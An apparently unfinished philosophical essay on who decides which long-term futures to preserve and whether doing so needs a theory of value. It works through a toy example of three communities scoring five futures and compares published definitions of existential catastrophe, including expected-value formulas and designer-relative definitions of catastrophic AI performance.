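# Who decides which futures are worth preserving, and can the choice avoid a theory of value?

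## What it means to choose which futures to preserve

Writers in moral philosophy, welfare economics, environmental ethics and law have tried in different ways to protect the long-term future. Over the past two decades, researchers in the younger field of human extinction and global catastrophe have joined them. They all want later generations to inherit a world with good possibilities in it, but they disagree about which possibilities those are. Some possible futures rule out others, and nobody has the means to protect them all, so somebody has to say which ones deserve protection, and why. Much of the debate is about who should decide, and whether their reasons have to include a theory of value, a general account of what makes one outcome better than another, which philosophers also call an axiology.

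A possible future is a complete way the world could go from now on. Nobody can describe even one in full, so in practice the phrase refers to a broad type, such as "people settle other planets". Counting everything that is merely possible would include far too much. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, borrows from the philosopher John Danaher the example of a world in which the pleasure of scratching one's knees is the only recognised good. We can't strictly rule out such a world, but we have no reason to expect it. Hopster therefore separates real possibilities, which can still develop from the state of the world at a given moment, from realistic possibilities, which people judge plausible given their best knowledge. He calls a possibility realistic only if it has some positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism that would lead to it or a historical precedent.

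A reachable future is a possible future that still has more than a negligible chance of happening. Reachability changes over time because a future can become more or less likely. People can act only on their estimate of what is reachable, and someone has to decide how small a chance counts as negligible.

A preservation criterion is a rule for picking out the possible futures that people should keep reachable. Keeping a future reachable differs from bringing it about. A town that leaves a strip of land free for a railway has not built the railway, and may never want to. Only one complete future will happen, but people can keep several open at once, including some that exclude one another. The philosopher Thomas Nagel used the word "promote" broadly enough to cover both activities. On his usage, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, an action promotes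 an outcome if not taking it would rule the outcome out. That usage is too broad for discussing preservation, because someone can have good reason to keep a future available that she would vote against today. Choosing not to preserve a future also differs from working to block it, which is a further decision.

### Five futures and three communities

We can compare different proposals using one small example. Suppose five futures are reachable, and three communities score each from 0 to 10. Community A holds that more welfare is better. Community B cares most about its place and its traditions. Community C puts avoiding suffering first.

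| Future | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: expansion into space | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| F2: a small stable population on Earth | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| F3: many separate communities | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| F4: comfortable life under one permanent authority | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| F5: extinction | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Futures kept at a pass mark of 5 | F1, F3 | F2, F3 | F2, F3, F5 |

The last row applies a very simple preservation criterion, under which every future that scores at least 5 must stay reachable. Only F3 is on all three lists, and F4 is on none. The pass mark is also a choice. At 4, A and C would both add F4. At 7, A would keep only F1 and C only F2, so no future would be on all three lists.

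C's list will look odd to many readers because it includes extinction, but some people do hold similar views. The forum post *Existential risk as common cause* grants that the end of the world is not the worst scenario if the alternative is suffering on an unimaginable scale for a very long time, and mentions colonisation as one way the number of suffering beings might grow. A's low score for F2 also reflects a real view. According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), one influential view of what humanity should avoid counts even a billion years of sustainable and equitable life as a failure if it lacks major technological progress.

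People in this field have also seriously proposed sorting futures into two classes. Under a rule of thumb called Maxipok, anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, though Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds four broad approaches to defining it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Maxipok on the ground that many other ways of improving the long-term future rival reducing existential risk in expected value. Any pass mark raises a similar worry because it hides differences among the futures that pass, so F1 and F3 both pass even though A scores them 10 and 6. Maxipok also differs from a preservation criterion because its followers want some OK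 outcome to arrive, whichever it is, and have no special interest in keeping each of them available.

Each column of these invented scores shows how a single community compares the futures. Comparing scores across a row requires assuming that a 6 from A means the same as a 6 from C. If that assumption holds, the scores can be added, and F3 comes first with 19, ahead of F2 with 18 and F1 with 15. But suppose A had used a scale from 0 to 30 and tripled all its scores. Its order of preference and the proportions between its scores would stay the same, and it would keep the same futures if it also tripled its pass mark. The totals, however, would put F1 first with 35, F3 second with 31 and F2 third with 22. The table cannot show which scale is right for A, so any proposal that compares scores across communities relies on an assumption that needs to be examined.

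### Three questions in "who decides?"

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that humanity should first reach safety and only then reflect, patiently and together, on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp ask "Who is 'we'?" and object that reaching safety already requires choices on which people disagree. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in overcoming its biological limits will regard slower technological progress as a risk, while someone else will see the risk in going faster. The objection is a good one, but "who decides?" combines at least three questions: who sets the standard, whose interests count under it, and whose evidence determines the probabilities.

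The standard-setter is the agent or community whose judgement fixes the preservation criterion. In the example, each community sets its own standard, so the list of futures to preserve changes with the setter, although the futures themselves do not. Before a larger group can set one standard together, somebody must decide whose views to include, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that these decisions come up in every collective choice, including when designers want AI systems to follow the ethical views of society. A group can vote on who gets to vote, but only under the rules it started with, so even the most inclusive standard-setter starts from a choice made by a narrower group. In the United States, for example, it was men who first voted to give women the vote.

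A standard can count someone's welfare without giving them a say in setting it. Most democracies don't let children vote, but children's interests still get attention because their parents vote and invest heavily in them. Baum thinks that future generations are worse placed. Research on time preference typically finds that people value future events less than present ones, and in 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin took it as axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Animals raise the same difficulty, and they could hardly vote even if everyone agreed that they matter. Community A could count the welfare of every member of B at full weight, find that F1 contains the most welfare, and close off F2 without asking B. B could then object that it had no say in setting the standard, and A could not answer that objection by showing how carefully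 it had counted.

People who share a standard can still disagree about the evidence. Suppose two people with the same standard both want to keep F3, but one puts its chance at one in fifty and the other at one in a million. The first sees something to protect, while the second may not count F3 as reachable at all. Disagreement this large is plausible. Cremer and Kemp report published estimates of existential catastrophe over the coming century of one in six and of more than one in four. They also report Martin Rees's estimate of one in two, though his figure includes the collapse of civilisation and so measures a wider class of events. They add that Ord's estimate for artificial intelligence, the largest contributor in his account, relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, and they doubt the survey's methods. They propose studying how likely a catastrophe is separately from the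 ethics of how bad it would be, though they concede that risk analysis will always remain partly subjective. The separation is still worth making, because moral argument won't settle a dispute over F3 that is really about forecasting and calls for better forecasts.

### Reasons that refer back to the agent

Some reasons for preserving a future are agent-neutral, meaning they hold for anyone, and others are agent-relative, meaning they hold only for a particular agent or community. Suppose a woman can make a friend happy with a phone call. If her reason is that the call would make someone happy, it is agent-neutral, and she would have just as much reason to call a stranger who would gain as much happiness. If her reason is that the call would make her own friend happy, it is agent-relative, because the principle behind it refers back to the person who has the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia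 of Philosophy uses this example to explain Nagel's version of the distinction. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, called a theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims.

Rønnow-Rasmussen (2009) observes in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy* that philosophers do not agree on whether the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative applies to values, reasons, principles or whole theories. The distinction is clear enough to work with for reasons and principles, and whether value itself can be agent-relative is a separate dispute.

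A's principle is agent-neutral, because it implies that anyone has a reason to keep a future reachable if that future contains more welfare. B's attachment is harder to classify, because its members would probably say "our traditions must survive" whichever of two things they meant. They could mean that every community has reason to keep reachable the futures in which its own traditions survive. That principle is agent-relative, and under it A has no reason to protect B's traditions. Or they could mean that the traditions of this particular valley are precious and that everyone, including A, has reason to protect them. That principle is agent-neutral even though it names a place, because naming a place does not refer back to the agent.

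Agent-relative reasons are distinct from moral relativism, despite the similar names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines metaethical relativism as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgements is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. A relativist would say that "F2 is worth preserving" may be true relative to B and false relative to A, with no further fact about who is right. Someone who believes in agent-relative reasons can hold that "B has reason to preserve its own traditions" is true for A as much as for B, even though A has different traditions and therefore a different aim. Confusingly, philosophers also use the phrase "agent relativism" for a kind of moral relativism in which the relevant standards are those of the person being judged. Descriptive moral relativism is only the empirical thesis that moral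 disagreement across societies is deep and outweighs the agreement, so one can accept it and still hold that most of the parties are mistaken.

### Uncertainty, pluralism and disagreement

The conflict between the table's columns could have more than one source. A member of community A may not know whether A's view of morality or C's is correct. This is moral uncertainty, and it would remain even if she knew every fact about how life in each future would go. If she is instead sure that welfare and tradition both matter, and that neither reduces to the other or to some third thing, she is a value pluralist. Or she may be sure that only welfare counts while her cousin in B is equally sure that this is wrong, in which case the two simply disagree.

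These conditions can occur together, but each calls for something different. If the woman is uncertain, one column may be right and the others wrong, and she needs one of the several methods for acting before she knows which. If she is a pluralist, every column may be correct but incomplete, because each may reflect one genuine value and leave out the rest. She may also have reason to regret a correct choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) presents this as an attraction of pluralism, because a person may regret giving up a lesser good if it was different from what she gained, but would have nothing to regret if she had only traded less of a thing for more of the same thing. Pluralism is not a form of relativism, because it does not imply that all value systems are equally true.

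When people disagree, the question becomes what they owe one another, which neither reflection nor regret will answer. Larmore's *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement* (1994) distinguishes the two ideas in its title and faults the political philosopher John Rawls for using the word "pluralism" misleadingly. Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* makes a related distinction between moral aggregation, which combines values or uncertain views, and social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. A method that suits one person in doubt may not suit three communities that have no doubts. Cremer and Kemp make this point about existing methods for moral uncertainty, and they regard the problem of extending those methods to collectives as unsolved.

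### Three readings of "without a theory of value"

People who hope to preserve futures without a theory of value may want to do so without any value judgements, without a complete theory, or without a theory that the affected people reject.

Selecting which futures to preserve requires an evaluative judgement. *Existential Risk* starts from the observation that a risk is a prospect somebody evaluates negatively, so calling something a risk requires specifying a standard. That standard can be as modest as the preferences of one particular decision maker. Preservation requires a standard too. Whoever keeps F3 and lets F4 go treats the two futures differently, and some difference between them has to justify that treatment if it is not to be arbitrary.

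One could try to avoid a theory of value by adopting a rule that can be applied without evaluating anything, such as "keep the three most probable futures". People who adopt that rule still need a reason for caring about probability. One could draw lots, but that makes sense only if one judges that no future is more worth preserving than the others. Or one could keep every future. Cremer and Kemp consider this option in connection with Ord, who treats humanity's potential as the entire set of possible futures. They reply that anyone who wants to keep options open presumably means options that are worth having. In the example, keeping every future would mean keeping both extinction and the permanent authority available. It would also soon become impracticable, because resources used to keep one future open can't be used for another.

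Choosing without a complete theory is far more promising. Five futures allow 120 strict rankings from best to worst. A's list, with F1 and F3 above the line and the other three below it, is compatible with 12 of them, so someone could draw it up with no opinion on whether F1 beats F3 or whether extinction is worse than F4. A selector may even believe that some of these comparisons have no answer. Chang, in *Introduction*, asks whether the incommensurability of two alternatives means there can be no justified choice between them. Some pluralists accept that it sometimes rules out a rational choice, and others deny that it has to. A pass mark avoids part of the difficulty because each future has to be compared only with the line, not with every other future. Cremer and Kemp propose something similar as an easier first step, which is to specify the dystopias that would be unacceptable under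 most theories of value before anyone attempts a shared picture of the best future. How much this approach can settle depends on how many cases are clear. F4 is clear because it fails in all three columns, but F1 is less so because it gets both the highest score in the table and a 2.

The remaining hope is to find a criterion that can be justified to the people it affects. Larmore describes it as a distinctively modern idea that political principles, being coercive, should be justifiable to everyone they bind, and should rest as far as possible on a minimal morality that reasonable people can share despite their different religions and conceptions of life. Preserving a future can involve coercion, such as forbidding some people to build, settle or launch. On this view, a theory of value is acceptable so long as nobody has to live under one they reasonably reject. F3 seems to fit, since each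 community keeps it for reasons of its own. But the three communities have not thereby agreed to keep only F3. If they protected nothing else, A would lose F1 and could object that it accepts no reason for the loss. This view also requires value judgments, because it rests on a moral commitment to justifying coercion and someone has to judge which objections are reasonable.

The reason for preserving a future need not be that the future is good. W. D. Ross, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as a leading pluralist, held that there are several basic duties with nothing in common, and that neither rightness nor goodness reduces to the other. A duty not to drive people off their land could forbid the steps that would close off F2 even if everyone agreed that F1 was the better future. Someone who appeals to such a duty does without a theory of value in the strict sense of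 an account of better and worse outcomes, though she still makes a moral judgement and has to defend it. (Some philosophers use "value" widely enough to include duties, and in that sense she still relies on a theory of value.) Her reason may also apply to fewer people than a judgement about outcomes would. If A once promised B to leave its valley alone, A has a reason to keep F2 reachable despite scoring it at 2, but the promise gives no such reason to C, who didn't make it.

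## Humanity's potential as the thing to preserve

Researchers who study human extinction and global catastrophe often describe humanity's potential as the thing to protect. They turn this into a preservation criterion by defining existential catastrophe, since deciding which losses count as one also decides which futures people must keep possible. The definitions have grown more precise over the years, but every one that covers more than extinction still requires someone to make a value judgment.

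In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, considered whose values to use in judging outcomes. He thought a utility function, which represents in numbers how strongly a particular agent prefers each outcome, might suit an adviser helping one decision maker. He chose a normative standard instead, meaning an ethically warranted assignment of value to outcomes, because he wanted to know what society's priorities ought to be. He didn't try to settle which moral theory is correct, but worked with a simplified version of one family of theories. In this version, a life usually has significant positive value, two similar lives have twice the value of one, and a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists.

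Deciding that the standard should be ethically warranted is separate from deciding to find it by adding up lives. Members of community B could agree to the first and still reject the second. The simplified theory is close to community A's outlook, and community C would object to it at once.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. Cremer and Kemp point out that his classification of such risks ties "desirable" to technological maturity, a stage at which economic productivity and control over nature are as high as they can feasibly be. In this classification, humanity can fail by dying out before it reaches that stage, by collapsing or levelling off on the way, by reaching it in an irredeemably flawed form, or by reaching it and then ruining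 itself. F2 involves little further technological progress, so it counts as a failure by levelling off, although B scores it at 9.

### The best future still open

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" broadly enough to include any new kinds of moral agent that people might give rise to. As Carlsmith explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Ord imagines the set of futures open to us and treats potential as some function of that set, but deliberately leaves the function unspecified. What counts as a loss of potential depends on that function. One could count the futures in the set, so that potential shrinks whenever an option disappears, or one could look only at the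 best of them.

The second idea, which Carlsmith describes as a simple approach, equates the value of our potential with the value of the best future open to us. An existential catastrophe then occurs when the best remaining future is worth only a small fraction of the best one we could previously reach. A community could apply this without much forecasting. It would have to name its favourite future, judge how much less the next best is worth, and decide whether each is still open.

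Greaves rejects this reading in her survey of the definitions, a 2023 working paper that *The Monist* published in 2024. One of her objections is that perhaps no future ever becomes literally impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom, so potential in this sense might never fall. She adds that counting only "live" possibilities would make potential depend on probability and not just on what is possible, because a possibility is live only when it is probable enough.

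Her other objection is a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world. Its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 5. The best future still possible is worth 100, as it was before the takeover, so on the simple approach humanity has lost nothing. Yet the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities, is now about 6. Greaves thinks the takeover is plainly an existential catastrophe, and I find it hard to see who would disagree.

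In the five-futures example too, whether B suffers a catastrophe depends entirely on how small a chance B is prepared to ignore. Suppose an event, such as a treaty that opens the planets to settlement, changes the probabilities of F1 to F5 from 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.05, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1. A's favourite future, F1, becomes much more likely. F2, the favourite of both B and C, becomes less likely but is still possible, so on the simple approach nobody has suffered a catastrophe. If B treats a probability of 0.05 as negligible, however, it must rule out F2 and F3, and the value of its best reachable future drops from 9 to 2.

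Ord also considers defining humanity's potential as the value we should expect if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves thinks this definition excludes cases it should include, such as a permanent dictatorship. People worry about such a dictatorship because they don't expect humanity to follow the best course, and the definition assumes that it will.

### Loss of expected value

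Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, used totalitarian regimes to test definitions of existential catastrophe. In their first example, a regime uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although most of the damage came with the regime. Under Bostrom's definition, the catastrophe is the takeover, which is the right result. But his definition has difficulty with their second example, in which humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. Denying that this takeover is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, because people have the same reasons to avoid it as in the first example. Yet calling it one becomes very odd if humanity does escape, since the loss was not permanent.

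Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. By this definition, entering the regime is one catastrophe, and later losing the hope of escape is a second. An escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that leaves expected value much greater than before. They suggest the origin of life as a probable example.

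The paper does not define value. Its phrase "whatever it is we care about" lets A, B or C supply its own scores, but does not identify who "we" are.

In developing this approach, Greaves asks why a definition of existential catastrophe should use expected value rather than the value an event actually destroys. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, the small delay changes which people are later born, and a century afterwards one of them sets up a permanent dictatorship. Judged by its actual results, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this arguably a little strange, though she doesn't think it refutes the definition based on actual value. A definition based on expected value avoids this result, because nobody could have foreseen that helping the stranger would lead to a dictatorship.

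Her formula compares the loss from an event with the loss from extinction. An event is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(event) > α × [E(now) − E(extinction)]

where E(now) is the expected value of the future before the event, E(event) is what it would be given the event, and E(extinction) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. The number α, which is less than 1, fixes how large a fraction has to be lost. Greaves suggests 90 per cent and says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable, because the concept itself is vague. Only differences appear in the formula, so a community could triple all its scores, or add ten to each, without changing any verdict. It therefore avoids the problem that arose when we tried to add scores across communities.

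Carlsmith notes that on definitions of this kind, merely getting bad news, such as learning that the universe is much smaller than you thought, could be an existential catastrophe. In a similar case from Greaves, a dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent and the public later finds out. Suppose people had put the chance of permanence at one in five. If they update on the discovery in the ordinary way, called conditioning, that chance rises to nearly one and expected value collapses, so the discovery counts as a catastrophe. Greaves would prefer to reserve the word for the takeover. She therefore interprets "given the event" using counterfactual imaging, which asks how things would go if the event happened, holding fixed whatever it doesn't cause. Finding evidence of permanence doesn't make a regime permanent, so the chance stays at one in five.

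Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind for the formula. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. She accepts that the verdict is then relative to an evaluator, since people may have different evidence. One could use the speaker's evidence, or perhaps that of humanity as a whole. She also considers using the chances that appear in theories of large-scale affairs, the kind President Kennedy meant when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Those chances don't depend on what anyone knows, but they may vary with the theory chosen, and she finds that complication unhelpful.

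Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. Without that condition, a sadist who created an astronomical number of tortured people this century could cause an existential catastrophe even if everything returned to normal by 2200. She considers this case unrealistic and excludes it to keep attention on the dangers that researchers worry about.

### Three verdicts on one event

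We can now apply the formula to the treaty, with α at one half and the changes in probability assumed to be permanent.

| Community | Expected value before | Expected value after | Loss | Loss from immediate extinction | Event's loss as a share of extinction's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 7.2 | none (gain of 2.0) | 5.2 | none |
| B | 5.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 57% |
| C | 5.3 | 3.75 | 1.55 | 0.3 | 517% |

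A sees a clear improvement. B sees an existential catastrophe, but only barely, and it would not count as one if α were 90 per cent. The probability of extinction is 0.1 both before and after, so an analyst who tracked only extinction would report no change.

Evidence can alter B's verdict too. A second member of B might have the same values but evidence that suggests the treaty will lead to probabilities of 0.45, 0.15, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. She would calculate an expected value of 3.15 after the event, a loss of 38 per cent, and so deny that it is a catastrophe. Better forecasts could lead these two to agree, but they wouldn't settle the disagreement between A and B, who are each applying the formula correctly.

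C scores extinction at 5, barely below its current expected value of 5.3, so extinction would be a loss of only 0.3. Half of that is 0.15, so even a loss of 0.2 would count as an existential catastrophe. If C scored extinction at 6, its expected value before the event would be 5.4, and extinction would be a gain of 0.6. Even an event that raised C's expected value by 0.2 would then satisfy the inequality.

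Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and acknowledges that her definitions pick out very bad events only if that is true. Some people doubt it because they give strong priority to reducing suffering, as C does. Others doubt that failing to create future people wrongs or harms anyone, or think that humans do so much damage to other species that the world would be better without them. Greaves notes that these people could still regard a technologically enabled dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, and that they would probably need a different benchmark, though she leaves open which one.

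C might use its own worst future, F1, as the benchmark. If F1 became certain, C's expected value would fall from 5.3 to 3, a loss of 2.3. The treaty lowers it by 1.55, which is 67 per cent of that loss, so C, like B, would call the treaty a catastrophe. This fixes the arithmetic, but C needs its own values to set the benchmark, and a "catastrophe" for C would no longer mean something comparable to extinction.

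### Can researchers study the risks without the values?

In the 2021 version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argued that definitions based on future value had tied the study of extinction to a narrow moral outlook, one that combines maximising total well-being with enthusiasm for posthuman life and a very strong concern for the distant future. They made the charge without qualification in the 2024 version, writing that defining existential risk by loss of value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system".

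Cremer and Kemp think it is risky for a field that advises governments to rely on an unrepresentative outlook, though they don't claim that such an outlook must be mistaken. As evidence that the outlook is uncommon, they cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men. Neither survey measures what the public thinks about the long-term future, and Cremer and Kemp call for far more research on that.

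Cremer and Kemp grant that "potential" and "expected value" are neutral in theory, but they doubt that Ord's definition stays neutral in practice. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an unrecovered collapse. People who care most about freedom, equality or virtue might not see why such a life must be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp find Bostrom's commitments easier to deal with because he states them openly, so a reader can identify and reject them.

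Cremer and Kemp also question the order of Ord's plan to reach safety first and reflect afterwards, because to know whether it is safe, humanity must already know which losses would destroy its potential. The more recent idea of viatopia, a society well placed to decide later, faces a version of this problem. Cremer and Kemp consider the reply that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would remove plenty of plausibly good options whatever one's values. They accept this for extinction and a few similar cases, but expect much more disagreement about others.

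They propose dividing the subject into four fields. Two would be mainly philosophical: extinction ethics, on how good or bad human extinction would be, and existential ethics, on the merits of different forms of society. The other two would be mainly scientific, one studying what contributes to global catastrophes and the other what contributes to extinction. An epidemiologist could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity without taking any view on space settlement.

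Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves, in correspondence, that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe, one with no evaluative concepts, might have advantages. One possible reason is that scientists in some settings discourage explicit talk of value, so a descriptive definition could make existential catastrophe easier to discuss with them. The other is that descriptive and evaluative definitions work differently when people disagree about values.

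Greaves is not convinced that either reason favours a descriptive definition. In scientific settings, she thinks it more natural to keep the concept evaluative, use it to choose the dangerous events, and then analyse those events separately in less evaluative terms. She also thinks a descriptive definition only changes what people disagree about. If "existential catastrophe" meant a doubling of the chance of permanent world government, A and B would agree that the treaty was one, since it raises the probability of F4 from 0.1 to 0.2, but they would then argue about how bad that was. With an evaluative definition, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and argue about whether the treaty is one. She doesn't think either argument is clearly more useful.

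This reply answers part of Cremer and Kemp's case well. "Invariably" is too strong, because the formula works with B's scores as well as with A's. A field is tied to one group by the habit of using only that group's scores, and the reply doesn't address their complaint about that habit. The two sides are closer on research practice than they look, since Greaves also favours analysing particular events separately from the ethics. But a scientist still has to choose which events to analyse. Cremer and Kemp allow for some overlap here, and say that judging whether a protective measure is proportionate will require some debate about forms of society.

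The one purely descriptive definition already in use, premature extinction, shows how values can guide a definition that doesn't mention them. Greaves starts with the extinction of the human species. She drops "human" because replacement by a successor species with our intelligence and sentience would be no catastrophe, and she drops the location because flourishing settlements on other planets would do as well as life on Earth. Her final definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She made each change by asking what would matter if it were lost, and B, which cares about its valley, would have kept the location.

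*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes existential catastrophe more broadly, as a family of endpoints. It records three features of a future separately: whether humans survive biologically, how much civilisational capacity remains, and whether people retain meaningful agency. The three need not share a scale, and the paper does not combine them into a severity score. Separating them helps an analyst distinguish a future in which people are alive but permanently powerless from one in which they are dead, but does not establish which is worse. The paper still defines existential AI risk by the destruction or drastic curtailment of humanity's future potential.

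### Catastrophe for a named agent

If the verdict depends on whose values we use, the definition of catastrophe could specify whose they are. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* discusses a definition by the philosopher Martin Peterson that does this. Each agent has a utility function and a threshold, and an outcome is catastrophic according to an agent if its utility for that agent is at or below the threshold. The agent can be a group or a whole society, provided it has collective preferences that a utility function can represent.

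If the threshold is 3 for all three communities, the catastrophic futures are F2 and F5 for A; F1, F4 and F5 for B; and only F1 for C. The method needs no extinction benchmark for C, so it works for a community that Greaves's formula couldn't handle. But it applies to outcomes and doesn't cover an event that only makes a bad outcome more likely.

Stefánsson also objects that, under Peterson's definition, whether deaths count as a catastrophe depends on how we divide events into outcomes. A train accident in Kaprun, Austria, killed 155 people, and the regional governor called it a catastrophe, but few would say the same of a year in which 552 people died on the country's roads. With a suitable threshold, the definition can reproduce that difference as long as each road accident is a separate outcome. But if a higher speed limit caused 155 extra deaths, we might regard them together as one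 outcome, which could then fall below the threshold and count as a catastrophe.

Calling an outcome a "catastrophe" does not change what an expected-utility maximiser will do, because such a person already weighs every outcome by its probability and gives no extra weight to those below some threshold. Peterson has proved that a special aversion to outcomes below a threshold conflicts with principles weaker than those of expected utility theory. Anyone who wants the word "catastrophe" to affect decisions must therefore give up part of the standard theory or define the word differently. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, for example, compares risks with the same expected number of deaths and calls the one with more deaths at a lower probability more catastrophic, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Stefánsson objects that this definition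 requires precise probabilities, which we lack for risks from artificial intelligence or from deliberate intervention in the climate.

Two recent papers on AI also measure catastrophe against one party's preferences. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy imagine a designer whose preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the AI system pursues an approximation. They place the threshold for catastrophe between two reference points. The upper point is the best expected result of behaviour chosen without any knowledge of the designer's preferences or the environment. For example, an untrained robot will probably fall over and lie there. The lower point is the expected result when a highly capable system rearranges the world to pursue an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences.

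The same researchers revise the reference points in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). Baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the system. Orthogonal value is what she can expect from a course of events that has no connection with her preferences, generated by the simplest possible random process. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

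baseline − performance ≥ η × (baseline − orthogonal)

This rearranges their inequality and has almost the same form as Greaves's, with an indifferent world in place of extinction. In a worked example on a 48-by-48 grid, baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0, so if η is one half, any performance of about 3.9 or less is catastrophic. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the designer's favourable starting state, and the other 3.7 comes from improvements people would keep making without the system.

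Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft, in which players build structures out of blocks, to show why a fall to orthogonal value would be so bad. Their designer has spent a long time building a city and has a phobia of spiders. A random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain no city, so she would lose everything people had built. But it would also contain no spider-shaped buildings, making it far better for her than what a malicious system could do. The definition makes sense only if baseline value is higher than orthogonal value, much as Greaves's formula makes sense only if extinction is bad.

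Marklund and colleagues explicitly define "catastrophic" from the designer's perspective. If another player hates the city, its destruction is still a catastrophe, because her preferences count only if the designer happens to care about them. That is reasonable when engineers want to know whether a system has failed the person who built it, but it is not enough for choosing futures. A can agree that the treaty is catastrophic for B, since that is a fact about B's preferences and the probabilities, and still have no reason to stop it. Bostrom wanted an ethically warranted standard partly because it would apply to A as well.

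### A world government that prevents extinction

All these definitions can exclude serious losses. Forethought illustrates this with a case called "Strong World Government". In it, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to unite under a strong central authority. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1 per cent to 0. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future worth 5 per cent less at every later time.

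The world government would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make the surviving future 5 per cent less valuable. If extinction is worth 0 and survival without the government is worth 1, expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, still recommends the government, because a 5 per cent loss isn't drastic enough to count as such a catastrophe. Forethought calls the 0.01 gained by preventing extinction "existential impact" and the 0.05 lost by making the surviving future worse "trajectory impact".

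Bostrom thinks the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. He could therefore reply that few choices in such a world would involve a permanent loss of 5 per cent. Forethought doubts that futures fall so clearly into these two groups. A permanent dictator could produce a society of almost any quality, depending on what he wanted.

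Greaves's formula only classifies events, so using it doesn't commit anyone to Maxipok. Someone who uses it can still reject the government because 0.95 is less than 0.99. But she would have to base that decision on the expected values themselves, since the loss is only about 4 per cent of the loss from extinction, which is too small to count as a catastrophe on any plausible threshold.

The 5 per cent is also someone's estimate of what diversity and freedom are worth. The government is the better choice for anyone who puts the loss below 1 per cent. For someone who thinks the government would halve the value of the future, the fall is from 0.99 to 0.5. That is slightly less than half the loss from extinction, so she could not call the government an existential catastrophe even with α at one half.

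## Counting the options that remain open

Definitions based on expected value let each community reach its own verdict. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their definition on a forum, one commenter complained that expected value is "all in the eye of the beholder", whereas whether extinction happens doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Another commenter passed on a suggestion from Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, that existential risk could be defined as a reduction in the number of options available. If that worked, people could tell how bad an event was by counting the options lost, without asking whether those options were good.

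The commenter who reported the idea thought it was probably doomed, because an objective count of options would measure only physical quantities that nobody cares about for their own sake. These might be how many particles people control, how many arrangements those particles can take, or how much energy and entropy people have. The commenter made this remark in passing and claimed little justification for it. But economists had been working on a closely related problem since at least the 1970s, and their results show fairly exactly what a count of options can and cannot do.

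### Three axioms that leave only counting

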